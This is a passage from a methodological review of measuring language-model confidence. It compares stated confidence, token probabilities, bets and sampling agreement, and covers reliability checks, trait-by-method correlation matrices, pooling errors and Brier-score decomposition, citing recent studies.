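Most of the improvement came from asking for a short answer, probably because chat models tend to reply to a bare question with a full sentence. They would then be unlikely to begin with a name on its own, whether or not it is correct, and the score would mostly reflect the model's style. When Kim and Kang started from the short-answer request instead of the bare question, the AUROC gap moved by only 0.050, and no change of winner had statistical support.

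These results support the rule of reading token probabilities after the prompt that produced the answer. A second set of answers, which the models wrote after the request for a short answer, also supports it. Token probability ranked these answers best when read after that same request (0.775, against 0.730 after the confidence prompt and 0.573 after the bare question).

### Rewording the request and the answer

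Stated confidence seems much steadier at first. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested ten confidence methods on 11 models, using ten wordings of the instruction to answer. For each question, it calculated the standard deviation of the confidence scores across the wordings that led to equivalent answers. Its robustness score is 1 minus the average of these standard deviations. Stated confidence scored 0.99 on science questions and 0.98 on questions about lesser-known facts, so it typically varied by one or two points out of 100.

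A score can also be steady because it hardly responds to anything. Xia and colleagues tested for this by sampling several answers to each question and comparing how much confidence differed between answers with different meanings and between answers with the same meaning. When the meaning changed, stated confidence differed by only 0.03 more on the science questions and 0.07 more on the less well-known facts. P(True) was more sensitive, at 0.18 and 0.25. P(IK) is computed from the question alone, so it was perfectly stable across rewordings of an answer but had zero sensitivity to a different answer.

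Ordinary accuracy measures can miss this problem. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues gave every answer to a question the same score, based only on the question's difficulty. These scores still had an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01.

Kim and Kang found a related weakness when they replaced the model's answer with one they supplied and asked for a probability. On trivia questions, the models gave the dataset's standard spelling of a correct answer 0.114 more confidence than the first accepted alternative, probably because the standard spelling was closer to what the models write themselves. Across all the datasets, the models gave the correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model. They gave the correct answer less confidence in 22% of these pairs and the same in 46%.

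The models gave absurd answers low confidence, averaging 0.183 for an answer taken from a different question. But when a model had originally been wrong, its confidence in its own mistake was 0.044 higher than in another model's mistake and about the same as in the correct answer. In these small models, stated confidence can identify an answer of the wrong type, but it is a weak guide to which of two plausible answers is right.

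### Round numbers

The tendency to reply with the same few numbers also makes stated confidence look steadier than it is. A model that always states 95% agrees with itself perfectly but gives no information. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, which concerns tests of people, points out that reliability across people depends on the spread of scores as well as their precision. The same applies across questions, so if every answer gets 95%, the ICC has no variance between answers to measure.

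This preference for round numbers persists even when the ends of the scale aren't round. Dai and Wang told six models to use a scale from 3 to 38, on which only 7 of the 36 whole numbers are multiples of five. Between 58% and 68% of the replies were still multiples of five, and 9% to 21% fell clearly outside the scale. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5.2 chose multiples of five 88.1% of the time even with the randomness setting raised to 1.

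When stated confidences cluster on a few values, correlations fall even if two methods agree. For example, token probability might rank ten questions from 1 (lowest) to 10 (highest), while the model states 100% confidence for the top five and 95% for the rest. The two methods never put a pair of questions in opposite orders, but the correlation between stated confidence and rank is 0.87. If the model states 100% for the top nine and 95% for the last, the correlation falls to 0.52. If it states 100% for all ten, the correlation can't be calculated. Using a rank correlation doesn't help, because the ties remain.

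Clustering can also make a correlation depend on a single question. Suppose two methods each give 50% to one question out of 100 and 95% to all the others. Their correlation is 1 if the 50% question is the same for both methods, and −0.01 if it is different.

When token probabilities are available, they can restore some of the lost detail. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, averaged over the digits that the model might have written. Suppose a model writes 95 after giving the tens digit a probability of 0.8 for 9 and 0.2 for 8, and the units digit a probability of 0.9 for 5 and 0.1 for 0. The averaged score is

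10 × (0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 8) + (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0) = 92.5.

Across four classification datasets, Qwen3-32B wrote between 8 and 12 different confidence scores, while averaging produced between 630 and 2,227 different scores. The written and averaged scores had an average rank correlation of 0.89, so averaging kept most of the original order. It raised AUROC only from 0.661 to 0.670. The extra detail mainly helps with choosing a threshold. On a sentiment task, reaching 98% accuracy meant rejecting 39.7% of answers with the written scores and 28.1% with the averaged ones.

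### Whether larger models or better prompts solve the problem

Kim and Kang's main results come from small models, but the AUROC gap moved more when they repeated the test on four models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. It moved by 0.202 to 0.295 on average, and the movement was statistically clear in all 16 settings. Xia and colleagues found that robustness improved slightly with size across models of up to 123 billion parameters, but inconsistently across methods.

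Commercial models' confidence scores also shift with the wording of the prompt. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash to judge 99 saved answers again under equivalent prompts. One prompt asked for the probability that the answer was right, and another for the probability that it was wrong, which the researchers subtracted from 1. The scores moved by a modest 0.043 to 0.084 on average from the original ones, and those for 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. The scores still separated right answers from wrong ones well, with AUROCs above 0.9. Each model had only eight or nine wrong answers, too few to show which wording is best.

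The objection about careless prompts is partly right. Asking for a short answer removed most of the shift in token probability. Multiple-choice questions also reduced it, since the model had to reply with a letter in every version. The AUROC gap then moved by only 0.043, and the same method always scored higher.

Careful prompting is a good remedy for unstable token probabilities, but it helps stated confidence less. Dai and Wang told GPT-5.2 to act as a well-calibrated forecaster, which made almost no difference to how informative its confidence was. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that praise, criticism or an irrelevant remark before the question raised the stated confidence of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Telling the models to make their confidence match their token probabilities had no significant effect. Stated confidence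 should therefore be measured with several wordings of the prompt.

### When to drop, average or keep a measure

Before applying any rule, the researcher has to remove values that the model never gave. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that some prompt wordings often produced replies with no readable confidence. Averaging over wordings would hide this failure. Software may also insert a default score when the model gives none. Cacioli found that 980 of one model's 1,500 confidence scores were a default of 50. An earlier version of the same paper had reported that DeepSeek-R1 was more confident when it was wrong. That result came from 71 refusals to answer, which the software had recorded as confident mistakes.

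Cacioli's corrected screen tests whether a measure separates right answers from wrong ones at all. It rejects a measure that gives high confidence to at least 95% of wrong answers or low confidence to at least half of the right ones, provided there is enough data to be sure. It accepts a measure only if confidence is significantly higher on right answers. In a test where 20 models chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer, 15 passed, one failed and the results for four were uncertain. The model that failed, DeepSeek-R1, withdrew 95% of its correct answers.

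This screen isn't fully reliable either. When Cacioli applied it to random halves of the questions, only 6 of the 20 verdicts stayed the same at least 90% of the time. Showing that a model is confident about nearly all its mistakes requires between 35 and 139 mistakes to examine, and strong models may not make that many. The verdict also depends on what counts as high confidence. With a cutoff of 50 out of 100, 24 of 33 models failed on stated confidence, but with a cutoff between 90 and 95, 28 or 29 passed. The screen is useful for spotting a broken measure, but a borderline verdict isn't enough reason to keep or drop a measure.

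When comparing methods, it is sensible to check first that each measure's values vary enough. Ghosh and colleagues required at least three distinct values, and it is reasonable to also require that no single value cover nine tenths of the questions. If stated confidence fails this test, the researcher can try a scale from 0 to 20, verbal labels or the average over digits, and drop the measure if none works.

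The next step is to calculate the ICC over repeats and at least five wordings. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) gives the conventional bands for human questionnaires, where an ICC below 0.50 is poor, 0.50 to 0.75 is moderate, and anything higher is good or excellent. With the lower end of the 95% interval as a cautious estimate, these bands give a simple rule:

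| Lower end of the ICC interval | Decision |
|---|---|
| Above 0.75 | Keep single measurements |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | Average at least three measurements |
| Below 0.50 | Drop the measure for comparisons between individual answers |

Averaging three measurements is enough in the middle band because it raises reliability from 0.50 to 0.75. If wording causes most of the variation, the average should cover different wordings, since repeating one prompt would keep that prompt's bias. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites some evidence for averaging in humans, where the average of a person's two confidence ratings was more accurate than the higher one.

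A low ICC with a high ordinary correlation means that the scores rise or fall together from one repeat to the next. Such a measure can still rank answers, but researchers should not compare its scores with a fixed betting threshold. If a token probability was read after the wrong prompt, the researcher should read it again after the right one, because averaging a bad reading with a good one makes the result less accurate. Researchers should also keep scores from different methods separate, because a combined score can't show whether the methods agree. Meyer and colleagues averaged stated confidence with sampling agreement and found no reliable improvement.

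Finally, a measure that passes should give a much lower score to an obviously wrong answer, such as one taken from another question. If it doesn't, its high reliability may only mean that its score doesn't depend on the answer. The researcher should set all these limits before looking at how the methods correlate, because otherwise it would be easy to drop whichever measure disagrees with the others and report that the rest converge.

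## Setting up the comparison and reading a disagreement

Suppose a model's stated confidence and its bets have both passed the reliability checks, and the two correlate at 0.35 across 200 questions. The correlation may be low because both measures are noisy. It may also overstate their agreement, because both measures could reflect how hard a question looks. Campbell and Fiske dealt with this problem by measuring at least two traits with at least two methods and examining all the correlations together.

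One of their examples shows that a single correlation can mislead. People's attitudes to their fathers and to their bosses correlated at 0.64 when both were measured by interview, but attitudes to the boss measured by interview and by checklist correlated at −0.10. The 0.64 may therefore reflect the interview method more than a general attitude to authority.

### Building the trait-by-method matrix

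Suppose a researcher takes 200 questions from one dataset and saves the answers of two models, A and B. The two traits are whether A's answer to a question is right and whether B's is, and model A judges both. B's correctness is a useful second trait because it is so similar to A's, and a measure that can't tell the two apart isn't specifically about A.

One method asks the model to state a number, and the other offers it a series of bets and records the point at which its choice switches. More similar methods could agree without telling us much. For example, in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026), several confidence scores were computed from the geometry of the same reasoning traces. They correlated at 0.91 to 0.94, and no way of combining them did better than using just one.

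In four separate contexts, model A sees a question with a saved answer, labelled as its own or as B's, and either states a probability or bets. Each question then has four scores, and the researcher correlates every pair of scores across the 200 questions. (The rows of data can also be models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) builds a matrix that way, which tests whether measures rank models alike.) Here is the result, with reliabilities in brackets:

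| | Own answer, stated | Other's answer, stated | Own answer, bet | Other's answer, bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer, stated | (0.70) | | | |
| Other's answer, stated | 0.80 | (0.70) | | |
| Own answer, bet | 0.35 | 0.30 | (0.60) | |
| Other's answer, bet | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.60 | (0.60) |

Campbell and Fiske set four criteria for such a matrix. The first is that measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to justify further study. Here those correlations are 0.35 and 0.33. With 200 questions, the 95% interval around 0.35 runs from about 0.22 to 0.47, so the correlation is above zero but weak. The two measures of A's own correctness share only 12% of their variance.

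These correlations should also be higher than those between measures that share neither trait nor method, which are both 0.30. They are higher by 0.05 and 0.03, but differences that small could easily be chance in a sample of this size. A's stated confidence in its own answer predicts its bets on B's answer almost as well as it predicts its bets on its own answer.

The matrix clearly fails the third criterion. Measures of the same trait should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits that share a method, but different traits correlate at 0.80 when both are measured by stated numbers and at 0.60 when both are measured by bets. Campbell and Fiske thought this failure was probably typical of research on individual differences, so it wouldn't be damning by itself. It is more serious here because the matrix also barely meets the second criterion.

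Their last criterion is that the traits should show the same pattern of correlations under every method. Two traits have only one correlation between them, so there is no pattern to compare. A third trait, such as whether most people could answer the question, would make the check possible.

Part of this pattern may arise because the two models get mostly the same questions right. The two traits are identical on any question where the models gave the same answer. If the traits correlated at about 0.86, a same-trait correlation of 0.35 would imply a correlation of 0.86 × 0.35, or 0.30, between different traits and methods, which is what the matrix shows. Psychologists studying honesty can't check this directly, but here the researcher can by grading both models' answers. If the overlap is that large, the matrix needs more questions on which only one of the models is right. The overlap still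 wouldn't explain why two stated numbers correlate at 0.80 when a stated number and a bet correlate at 0.35.

### Correcting for unreliability

The standard correction for random error divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂).

For A's stated confidence and bets, this is 0.35 / √(0.70 × 0.60) = 0.35 / 0.648, or about 0.54. It estimates how strongly the two measures would correlate if neither had any random error. Convergence now looks moderate, but the 95% interval also widens, to between 0.34 and 0.72.

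Correcting only this correlation would be misleading. Correction also raises the 0.30 between A's stated confidence in its own answer and its bets on B's to 0.46, so discrimination is no better than before. The 0.80 between the two stated measures becomes 0.80 / 0.70 = 1.14, which is impossible for a correlation. A result above 1 can be a sampling accident, but it often means that the errors weren't independent. For example, the researcher may have calculated reliability across several wordings of the prompt, then used a single wording for both stated measures. The effects of wording would then lower the estimated reliability but raise the correlation.

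The correction can also be too small, because the reliability it uses can count a response habit as part of the trait. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a battery of personality and risk questionnaires and tasks. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability, was between 0.85 and 0.96 on instruments where nearly every item pointed the same way. When instruments balanced the direction of their items, consistency fell to about zero, because the models had mostly been consistent in favouring one end of the scale.

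The corrected figure helps show whether two methods measure the same thing. Software that takes each measurement only once has to use the noisy scores, so the uncorrected 0.35 is the figure to report for that use.

### Choosing a correlation

Rank correlation is a better default than ordinary correlation for comparing confidence measures. Ordinary correlation assumes a straight-line relation between two scores, which is unlikely when one of them clusters near 100%. Suppose a model states confidences of 50, 90, 95, 99 and 100% on five questions, and its bets imply 30, 40, 50, 60 and 95%. The ordinary correlation is only 0.68, although both methods put the questions in the same order. The rank correlation, which replaces each score with its position in the order, is 1.

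Ordinary correlation can mislead when both measures are yes/no, so they need a different statistic. Suppose a model states more than 67% confidence on 90 of 100 questions but accepts a bet with a 67% threshold on only 30 of those 90, and on none of the other 10. No accepted bet contradicts the stated confidence, yet the correlation between the two yes/no scores is only 0.22. The bets could come from the same sense of certainty with a stricter cutoff.

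Tetrachoric correlation allows for different cutoffs. It assumes that each yes or no comes from a hidden, normally distributed signal crossing a threshold. The researcher sets each threshold to match how often that measure gives a yes, then finds the correlation between the hidden signals that would produce the observed number of joint yeses. When both measures give a yes half the time, there is a simple formula:

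share of joint yeses = 1/4 + arcsin(r) / 2π.

If two measures each give yes on 150 of 300 questions, and both give yes on 100 of them, the share is 1/3 and r is 0.50. The ordinary correlation would be 0.33. In the earlier example, where every accepted bet fell among the confident answers, the tetrachoric estimate is 1.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, used tetrachoric correlations to compare yes/no confidence across 20 models, because two models can agree on which questions are hard but differ in how readily they say yes. They didn't test the method's assumption that the underlying signals are normally distributed, and they think it is almost certainly wrong. On two benchmarks, of science coding and olympiad mathematics, the correlations didn't form a valid correlation matrix. It is therefore better to collect graded scores where possible.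 For example, a series of bets is better than one bet, because the points at which a model switches its choice can go straight into a rank correlation.

### Splitting a score into trait, method and noise

Campbell and Fiske's criteria compare correlations by eye. A factor model goes further and estimates how much of each score comes from each source:

score = trait + method + noise.

The invented matrix is small enough to do by hand if we assume that both methods reflect the trait equally well and that the methods are unrelated to each other. The same-trait correlations average 0.34, so the trait accounts for 34% of the variance in each score. For the method's share, we take the correlation between different traits with the same method and subtract the correlation when the method differs too. That gives 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 for stated numbers and 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 for bets. Noise is the remainder:

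| Method | Trait | Method effect | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 34% | 50% | 16% |
| Bet | 34% | 30% | 36% |

On these figures, half the variation in stated confidence has to do with stating numbers. Noise accounts for 16% of it, less than the 30% implied by a reliability of 0.70, which again suggests that the two stated measures shared some error.

However, the split depends heavily on the assumption that both methods reflect the trait equally. The same correlations fit just as well if the trait accounts for 60% of the variance in stated numbers and only 19% in bets. We can't tell from the data which method is better, and any such split based on two traits and two methods mostly reflects the paper's assumptions.

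With three or more traits and methods, researchers can fit a fuller model in which traits can correlate with each other, as can methods. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this model often fails to reach a solution or returns negative variances, even on data simulated to fit it. Simpler versions forbid correlations between methods, remove one method factor, or treat method effects as correlated errors, but experts don't agree on which version to use.

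Marsh and colleagues propose measuring every combination of trait and method in several ways, estimating the correlations with random error removed, and then testing Campbell and Fiske's criteria directly on those correlations. This suits language models because three wordings of each request are easy to write and run. Marsh and colleagues also point out that what counts as trait and what counts as method depends on the purpose of the study. For example, a model's habit of stating 95% confidence is a nuisance to someone measuring self-knowledge, but it is what someone studying how confident the model sounds to users wants to measure.

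A simpler model can separate belief from a general preference for high numbers. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff add a bias term to each reply and estimate it from questions that point in opposite directions. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that its answer is right and, in a separate context, a 30% chance that it is wrong. On a scale with a midpoint of 50, the estimates are

belief = 50 + (90 − 30)/2 = 80, bias = (90 + 30)/2 − 50 = 10.

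In their personality data, this kind of bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the stable differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% of those between people. A constant bias doesn't affect correlations across questions within one model, but it would badly distort a comparison of two models' average confidence.

### The pooling error

The 200 questions in the invented matrix came from one dataset for a reason. Suppose a researcher instead combines four easy questions with four hard ones:

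| Dataset | Stated confidence (%) | Confidence implied by bets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90, 90, 100, 100 | 80, 90, 80, 90 |
| Hard | 40, 40, 50, 50 | 30, 40, 30, 40 |

The correlation between the two methods is exactly zero within each dataset but 0.96 over all eight questions. Both methods' scores reflect that one dataset is harder than the other. This is real agreement, but within a dataset, one method's scores don't help predict which questions the other will rate as doubtful.

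Ghosh and colleagues compared models' stated confidence with the scores from a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The raw scores had a rank correlation of 0.086 when pooled over their models and datasets. After they calibrated the scores separately for each combination of model and dataset, the pooled correlation was 0.83. They attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between the combinations, so the 0.83 is not evidence that the two methods converge.

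Pooling can also hide a relation. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) tested whether statistics of a model's internal representations could predict which texts in several African languages would be difficult. After controlling for language, one statistic's correlation with the outcome fell from 0.296 to 0.061, while another's strengthened from −0.009 to −0.127. A researcher who looked only at the pooled correlations would have kept the wrong statistic.

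The remedy is to correlate scores within each dataset, or to subtract each dataset's average from its scores first. *EviDial* (2026), a study of automated depression assessment, applied similar centring to a trait-by-method matrix with nine symptoms as traits and five protocols as methods. Subtracting each participant's average lowered the correlation between different symptoms under the same protocol from 0.309 to −0.069, while the correlation for the same symptom across protocols fell only from 0.738 to 0.620. Most of what looked like a method effect came from differences between participants.

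Scores should be centred by subtracting the dataset's average. In the two-trait matrix above, subtracting each question's average over A and B instead would make the two stated scores negatives of each other, with a correlation of −1.

AUROC has the same weakness, because it compares right answers with wrong answers to other questions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) separated same-question from different-question comparisons for a certainty score computed from token probabilities. The right reasoning trace scored higher than the wrong one in 58.3% of same-question pairs and 80.1% of different-question pairs. Different-question pairs made up 99% of the total, so the pooled AUROC was 0.799 and barely reflected the weaker same-question result.

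*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports an even starker case. A predictor given only each task's difficulty had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 but exactly 0.500 within tasks. Predictors that used information from the current attempt scored between 0.732 and 0.752 pooled, but at most 0.542 within tasks.

One method can have a higher AUROC than another on every dataset and a lower one when the datasets are pooled. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) construct an example in which a method separates right from wrong answers perfectly within each of three datasets, but scores almost every answer in one dataset above every answer in the next. Its AUROC is 1 on any single dataset, 0.75 on an even mixture of two and 0.67 on an even mixture of all three. A second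 method with a constant AUROC of 0.71 is therefore worse on every dataset and every pair, but better on the full mixture. The paper also compares 35 uncertainty methods on 11,019 answers from one model. In 66 pairs of methods, one had the higher AUROC on all four datasets but the lower one on some mixture of them. Aligning the score distributions across datasets removed all 66 reversals.

### Five explanations of a disagreement

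Campbell and Fiske listed three possibilities when two methods fail to converge: neither method measures the trait, only one does, or the trait isn't a single thing. Researchers can repeat and alter every measurement on a language model, so they can be more specific about why the methods disagree.

Noise is the easiest explanation to check, because its effect on the correlation can be calculated. In the example, averaging five readings of each measure, each with a different wording of the prompt, would raise the reliabilities from 0.70 and 0.60 to 0.92 and 0.88. The correlation between A's stated confidence and its bets should then rise from 0.35 to about 0.49. If it stays at 0.35, noise isn't the problem. If it reaches 0.49, noise explains part of the disagreement, but something else is still keeping the correlation well below 1.

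A restricted range is a likely cause of disagreement when one measure barely varies. In Ghosh and colleagues' data, the stated numbers were mostly 90 or above, and their rank correlation with the choice to answer or pass was −0.069. Verbal labels had a somewhat stronger correlation, at 0.247. A researcher can test for a restricted range by restoring the variation and checking whether the correlation rises. If the replies cluster near the top of the scale, the researcher can change the scale, as *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) planned to do by asking again with categories. If the questions are all easy, the researcher should add harder ones from the same source, because adding a separate hard dataset would bring back the pooling error.

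The opposite mistake is to count agreement on questions that no one would dispute. Moran and Whiting found a correlation of 0.591 between the models' shared confidence and shared performance on general-knowledge questions, which fell to 0.230 when they kept only questions that divided the models in both confidence and performance. Narrowing the range inevitably lowers the correlation somewhat, so the two figures should appear together. Campbell and Fiske thought a range that differs between traits was even more dangerous. If model B gets 98% of the questions right and model A gets 60%, the measures of A's correctness have far more room to correlate than the measures of B's.

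Disagreements caused by different thresholds or payoffs all run in one direction. A model that bets only with a large margin in its favour will decline many bets on answers it rates as likely, but it won't accept bets on answers it rates as unlikely. The tetrachoric correlation will be much higher than the ordinary one, and the model will start accepting bets if the researcher improves the odds enough. If the model accepts some bets on answers it gives a 20% chance but declines bets at the same odds on answers it gives a 90% chance, no single threshold can explain its choices.

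Two measures may also have different targets. Ghosh and colleagues trained their probe to predict whether a model's repeated answers would disagree, whereas the stated confidence was about whether an answer was correct. If a model always repeats the same mistake, the probe should predict little disagreement and stated confidence should be low, so the two scores would not contradict each other. To test this explanation, the researcher can grade both scores against both targets. If the probe predicts consistency better and stated confidence predicts correctness better, the measures probably have different targets. The researcher can then retrain the probe on correctness, or change the confidence question to ask about consistency, and see whether the correlation rises.

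The last explanation is that the model has separate internal signals, and each method draws on a different one. This is the most interesting explanation, but it needs the most evidence because any of the other four can produce the same disagreement. After ruling those out, the researcher can check whether each measure improves predictions of correctness when the other is already known. If only one does, the other is simply a worse measure. In the earlier example, each method caught a different two of the model's four wrong answers, so taking the lower of the two scores would catch all four.

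Stated confidence and bets could both carry useful information and still reflect a single signal that each method measures imperfectly. With an open model, a researcher can test this by altering the internal activations. It would be evidence of separate signals if one change shifted stated confidence but not the bets, and another did the reverse. Finding only the first would be weaker evidence, because the change might just affect how the model writes numbers.

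### Whether criteria from human psychology transfer to models

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) makes a serious case against borrowing from psychology at all. It compares giving a language model a personality test with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may return a number, but the robot has no pulse. Psychologists choose and weight a test's questions using answers from a particular human population, which doesn't include language models. The trait a test measures may also not exist in the same form in a model.

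Their formal requirement is measurement invariance. For a score X, a trait ξ and a group g,

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ),

where F is the distribution of scores. Two groups with the same level of the trait must therefore have the same distribution of scores. If people and models differ in this respect, comparing their results is meaningless.

The evidence mostly suggests that psychological tests written for people don't measure the same things in language models. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores didn't match the models' behaviour in realistic tasks and sometimes correlated negatively with it. In Meyer, Garcia and Wulff's study, people who agreed with statements such as "I worry about things" tended to disagree with their opposites, with correlations of −0.69 to −0.82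 across five personality traits. Models tended to agree with both, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.81.

Yet Meyer, Garcia and Wulff discovered this with a standard psychometric method, and they conclude that researchers should borrow psychology's formal frameworks along with its tests. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) makes a similar argument about validity scales, which clinicians use to detect people who answer out of habit or exaggerate. When adapted to models' confidence reports, these scales showed the same structure as the clinical ones, with two dimensions covering 94.6% of the variance. The paper argues that the structures match because detecting a response habit is the same statistical problem in people and models. It claims only that the scales identify informative confidence reports, and leaves open whether the models introspect.

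*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) takes a middle position. It says a poor fit between a model's answers and the expected structure may mean the test needs a new design, rather than that the construct is absent. It still requires invariance for comparing average scores between models. Some researchers find this requirement too strict, and *GYROval* (2026) notes that an established human survey of values fails the strict form of the invariance test across human populations.

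The objections to human tests apply less to the matrix in this section. Nobody calibrated its questions on people, and the researcher can grade the answers as right or wrong, which is impossible for questions about extraversion. Its criteria use correlations across questions within one model, so they don't require human norms. Invariance becomes a problem when comparing models. If models A and B both get 70% of a set of questions right, but A's average stated confidence is 95% and B's is 75%, A's higher confidence doesn't show that it knows more about itself, even if stated confidence is a good measure within each model.

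Two assumptions from psychology transfer poorly. The first is random sampling. Psychologists can sample people from a population, but benchmark questions are rarely a random sample of anything, so a correlation of 0.35 may not hold on another dataset. The second is that the measures come from separate observers. This is true of teammates who rate a person, but a model's stated confidence and its bet both come from the same network, often after nearly the same text. The two measures can be more or less independent, and the researcher has to test this, with a trait such as B's correctness, before treating their agreement as confirmation.

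## Stated confidence against token probabilities and repeated sampling

Ghosh and colleagues ran the most complete comparison so far of stated confidence, repeated sampling and a model's internal activations. They tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on six sets of questions. Three sets were factual, with one about well-known subjects, one about obscure subjects and one from a benchmark designed to be hard. The other three were mathematics problems, from school arithmetic to difficult competition questions. Each model answered 500 questions from each set.

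The researchers fixed five hypotheses and their pass marks in advance. The results contradicted two, failed to support a third and partly supported a fourth. They couldn't test the fifth, which compared a model with and without assistant training, because the version without that training used essentially only two of the five confidence labels.

### Three ways of asking

One of the contradicted hypotheses was that confidence would be consistent across three formats, with rank correlations of at least 0.60. The formats were a whole number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice to answer or pass, with a penalty of 2 for a wrong answer. The number and the label correlated at only 0.126. The pass decision correlated with the number at −0.069 and with the label at 0.247.

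The third format is really a decision with payoffs, not stated confidence, so a model could have the same belief in all three formats and still pass more or less often than that belief justifies. A yes/no decision also can't correlate perfectly with a graded score. The highest possible rank correlation is 0.87 if the model passes on half the questions and 0.77 if it passes on 27% of them. Both limits are above 0.60, so they don't explain correlations near zero, but they make the target harder to reach.

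The correlation of 0.126 between the number and the label is more damaging, because both are direct reports of how likely the answer is to be right. The likely cause is the restricted range described earlier, with 87% of the numbers at 90 or above. This makes the number a very poor measure in these models, but it is weaker evidence about the labels, which Ghosh and colleagues used as stated confidence in their later comparisons.

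### Agreement with the probe

The probe read the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Its pooled correlation with stated confidence was 0.086, but it tracked sampling agreement moderately well in most combinations of model and question set.

The agreement between the probe and sampling is partly built in, because Ghosh and colleagues trained the probe to predict disagreement among sampled answers. It is therefore limited evidence that these two methods measure the same thing while stated confidence measures something else. A simple classifier given only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe in 12 of the 24 usable combinations, including 9 of the 11 on factual questions. This comparison used the first layer at which the probe worked. The probe may have partly learned which topics are difficult for a model, so a low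 correlation between the probe and stated confidence is weak evidence that stated confidence doesn't reflect the model's internal state.

The correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose to 0.83 after calibration, mostly because calibration replaces each score with the success rate of similar scores in the same combination of model and question set. If a measure carries little information, its calibrated scores will all be close to the overall success rate for that combination.

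Suppose a model gets 80% of an easy set right and 20% of a hard set, and two methods produce scores that are pure noise. After calibration, both methods give scores near 0.8 on the easy set and near 0.2 on the hard one. If the scores within each set have a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance is 0.09 between sets and 0.01 within them. The pooled correlation is then 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01) = 0.90, even though the two methods' scores are uncorrelated within each set.

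### Splitting the Brier score

The other contradicted hypothesis was that sampling agreement would be the best calibrated, followed by the probe and then stated confidence. On the preregistered test, the three had almost the same ECE, between 0.036 and 0.043. To see whether they were equally useful, Ghosh and colleagues split the Brier score, the mean squared error of the confidence scores, into parts. If we sort answers into groups with similar confidence,

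Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty,

calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N)(cₖ − aₖ)²,

resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − a)²,

uncertainty = a(1 − a).

Here N is the number of answers, nₖ is the number in group k, cₖ is their average confidence, aₖ is the share of them that are right, and a is the share of all answers that are right. Forecasters usually call the first term "reliability", although it is unrelated to whether a measure gives consistent results. Resolution is high when some groups are mostly right and others mostly wrong. Uncertainty depends only on the overall success rate, so it is the same for every method.

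In the ten-question example from the start, the model's stated confidence was 90% on five questions, of which it got four right, and 60% on the other five, of which it got three right. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005, its resolution is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.010, and the uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Its Brier score is 0.005 − 0.010 + 0.21 = 0.205. A forecaster who states 70% every time has no calibration error and no resolution, so their Brier score is 0.21. Lower is better, so the model has the better score despite its worse calibration.

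These are the results for the 842 test questions with a usable score from all three methods:

| Method | ECE | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (labels) | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The models got 28% of these questions right, which gives an uncertainty of 0.202. Stated confidence removed about 16% of that uncertainty, and sampling agreement removed about 31%. Compared with stated confidence, sampling agreement had a larger calibration error, which added 0.006 to its Brier score, but its higher resolution subtracted 0.032. It therefore had the better Brier score even though its ECE was nearly twice as high. Stated confidence stayed near the average success rate, and in nine of the ten combinations that supplied these questions it never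 exceeded 0.50 after calibration.

The twofold difference in resolution may be an underestimate. The 842 questions come from sets of different difficulty, and a method gains some resolution just by giving lower scores on harder sets. If all three methods gained about the same amount this way, subtracting that amount would increase the ratio between their resolutions.

The same low ceiling on stated confidence produced a misleading count of disagreements. With a cutoff of 0.5, Ghosh and colleagues found 90 answers with low stated confidence and high sampling agreement, but only nine with the reverse. Stated confidence was so rarely above 0.5 that the reverse pattern could hardly occur, so the imbalance does not establish underconfidence. Without a cutoff, the average difference between the two scores was −0.006, and none of the question features the researchers examined, such as length, predicted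 the difference.

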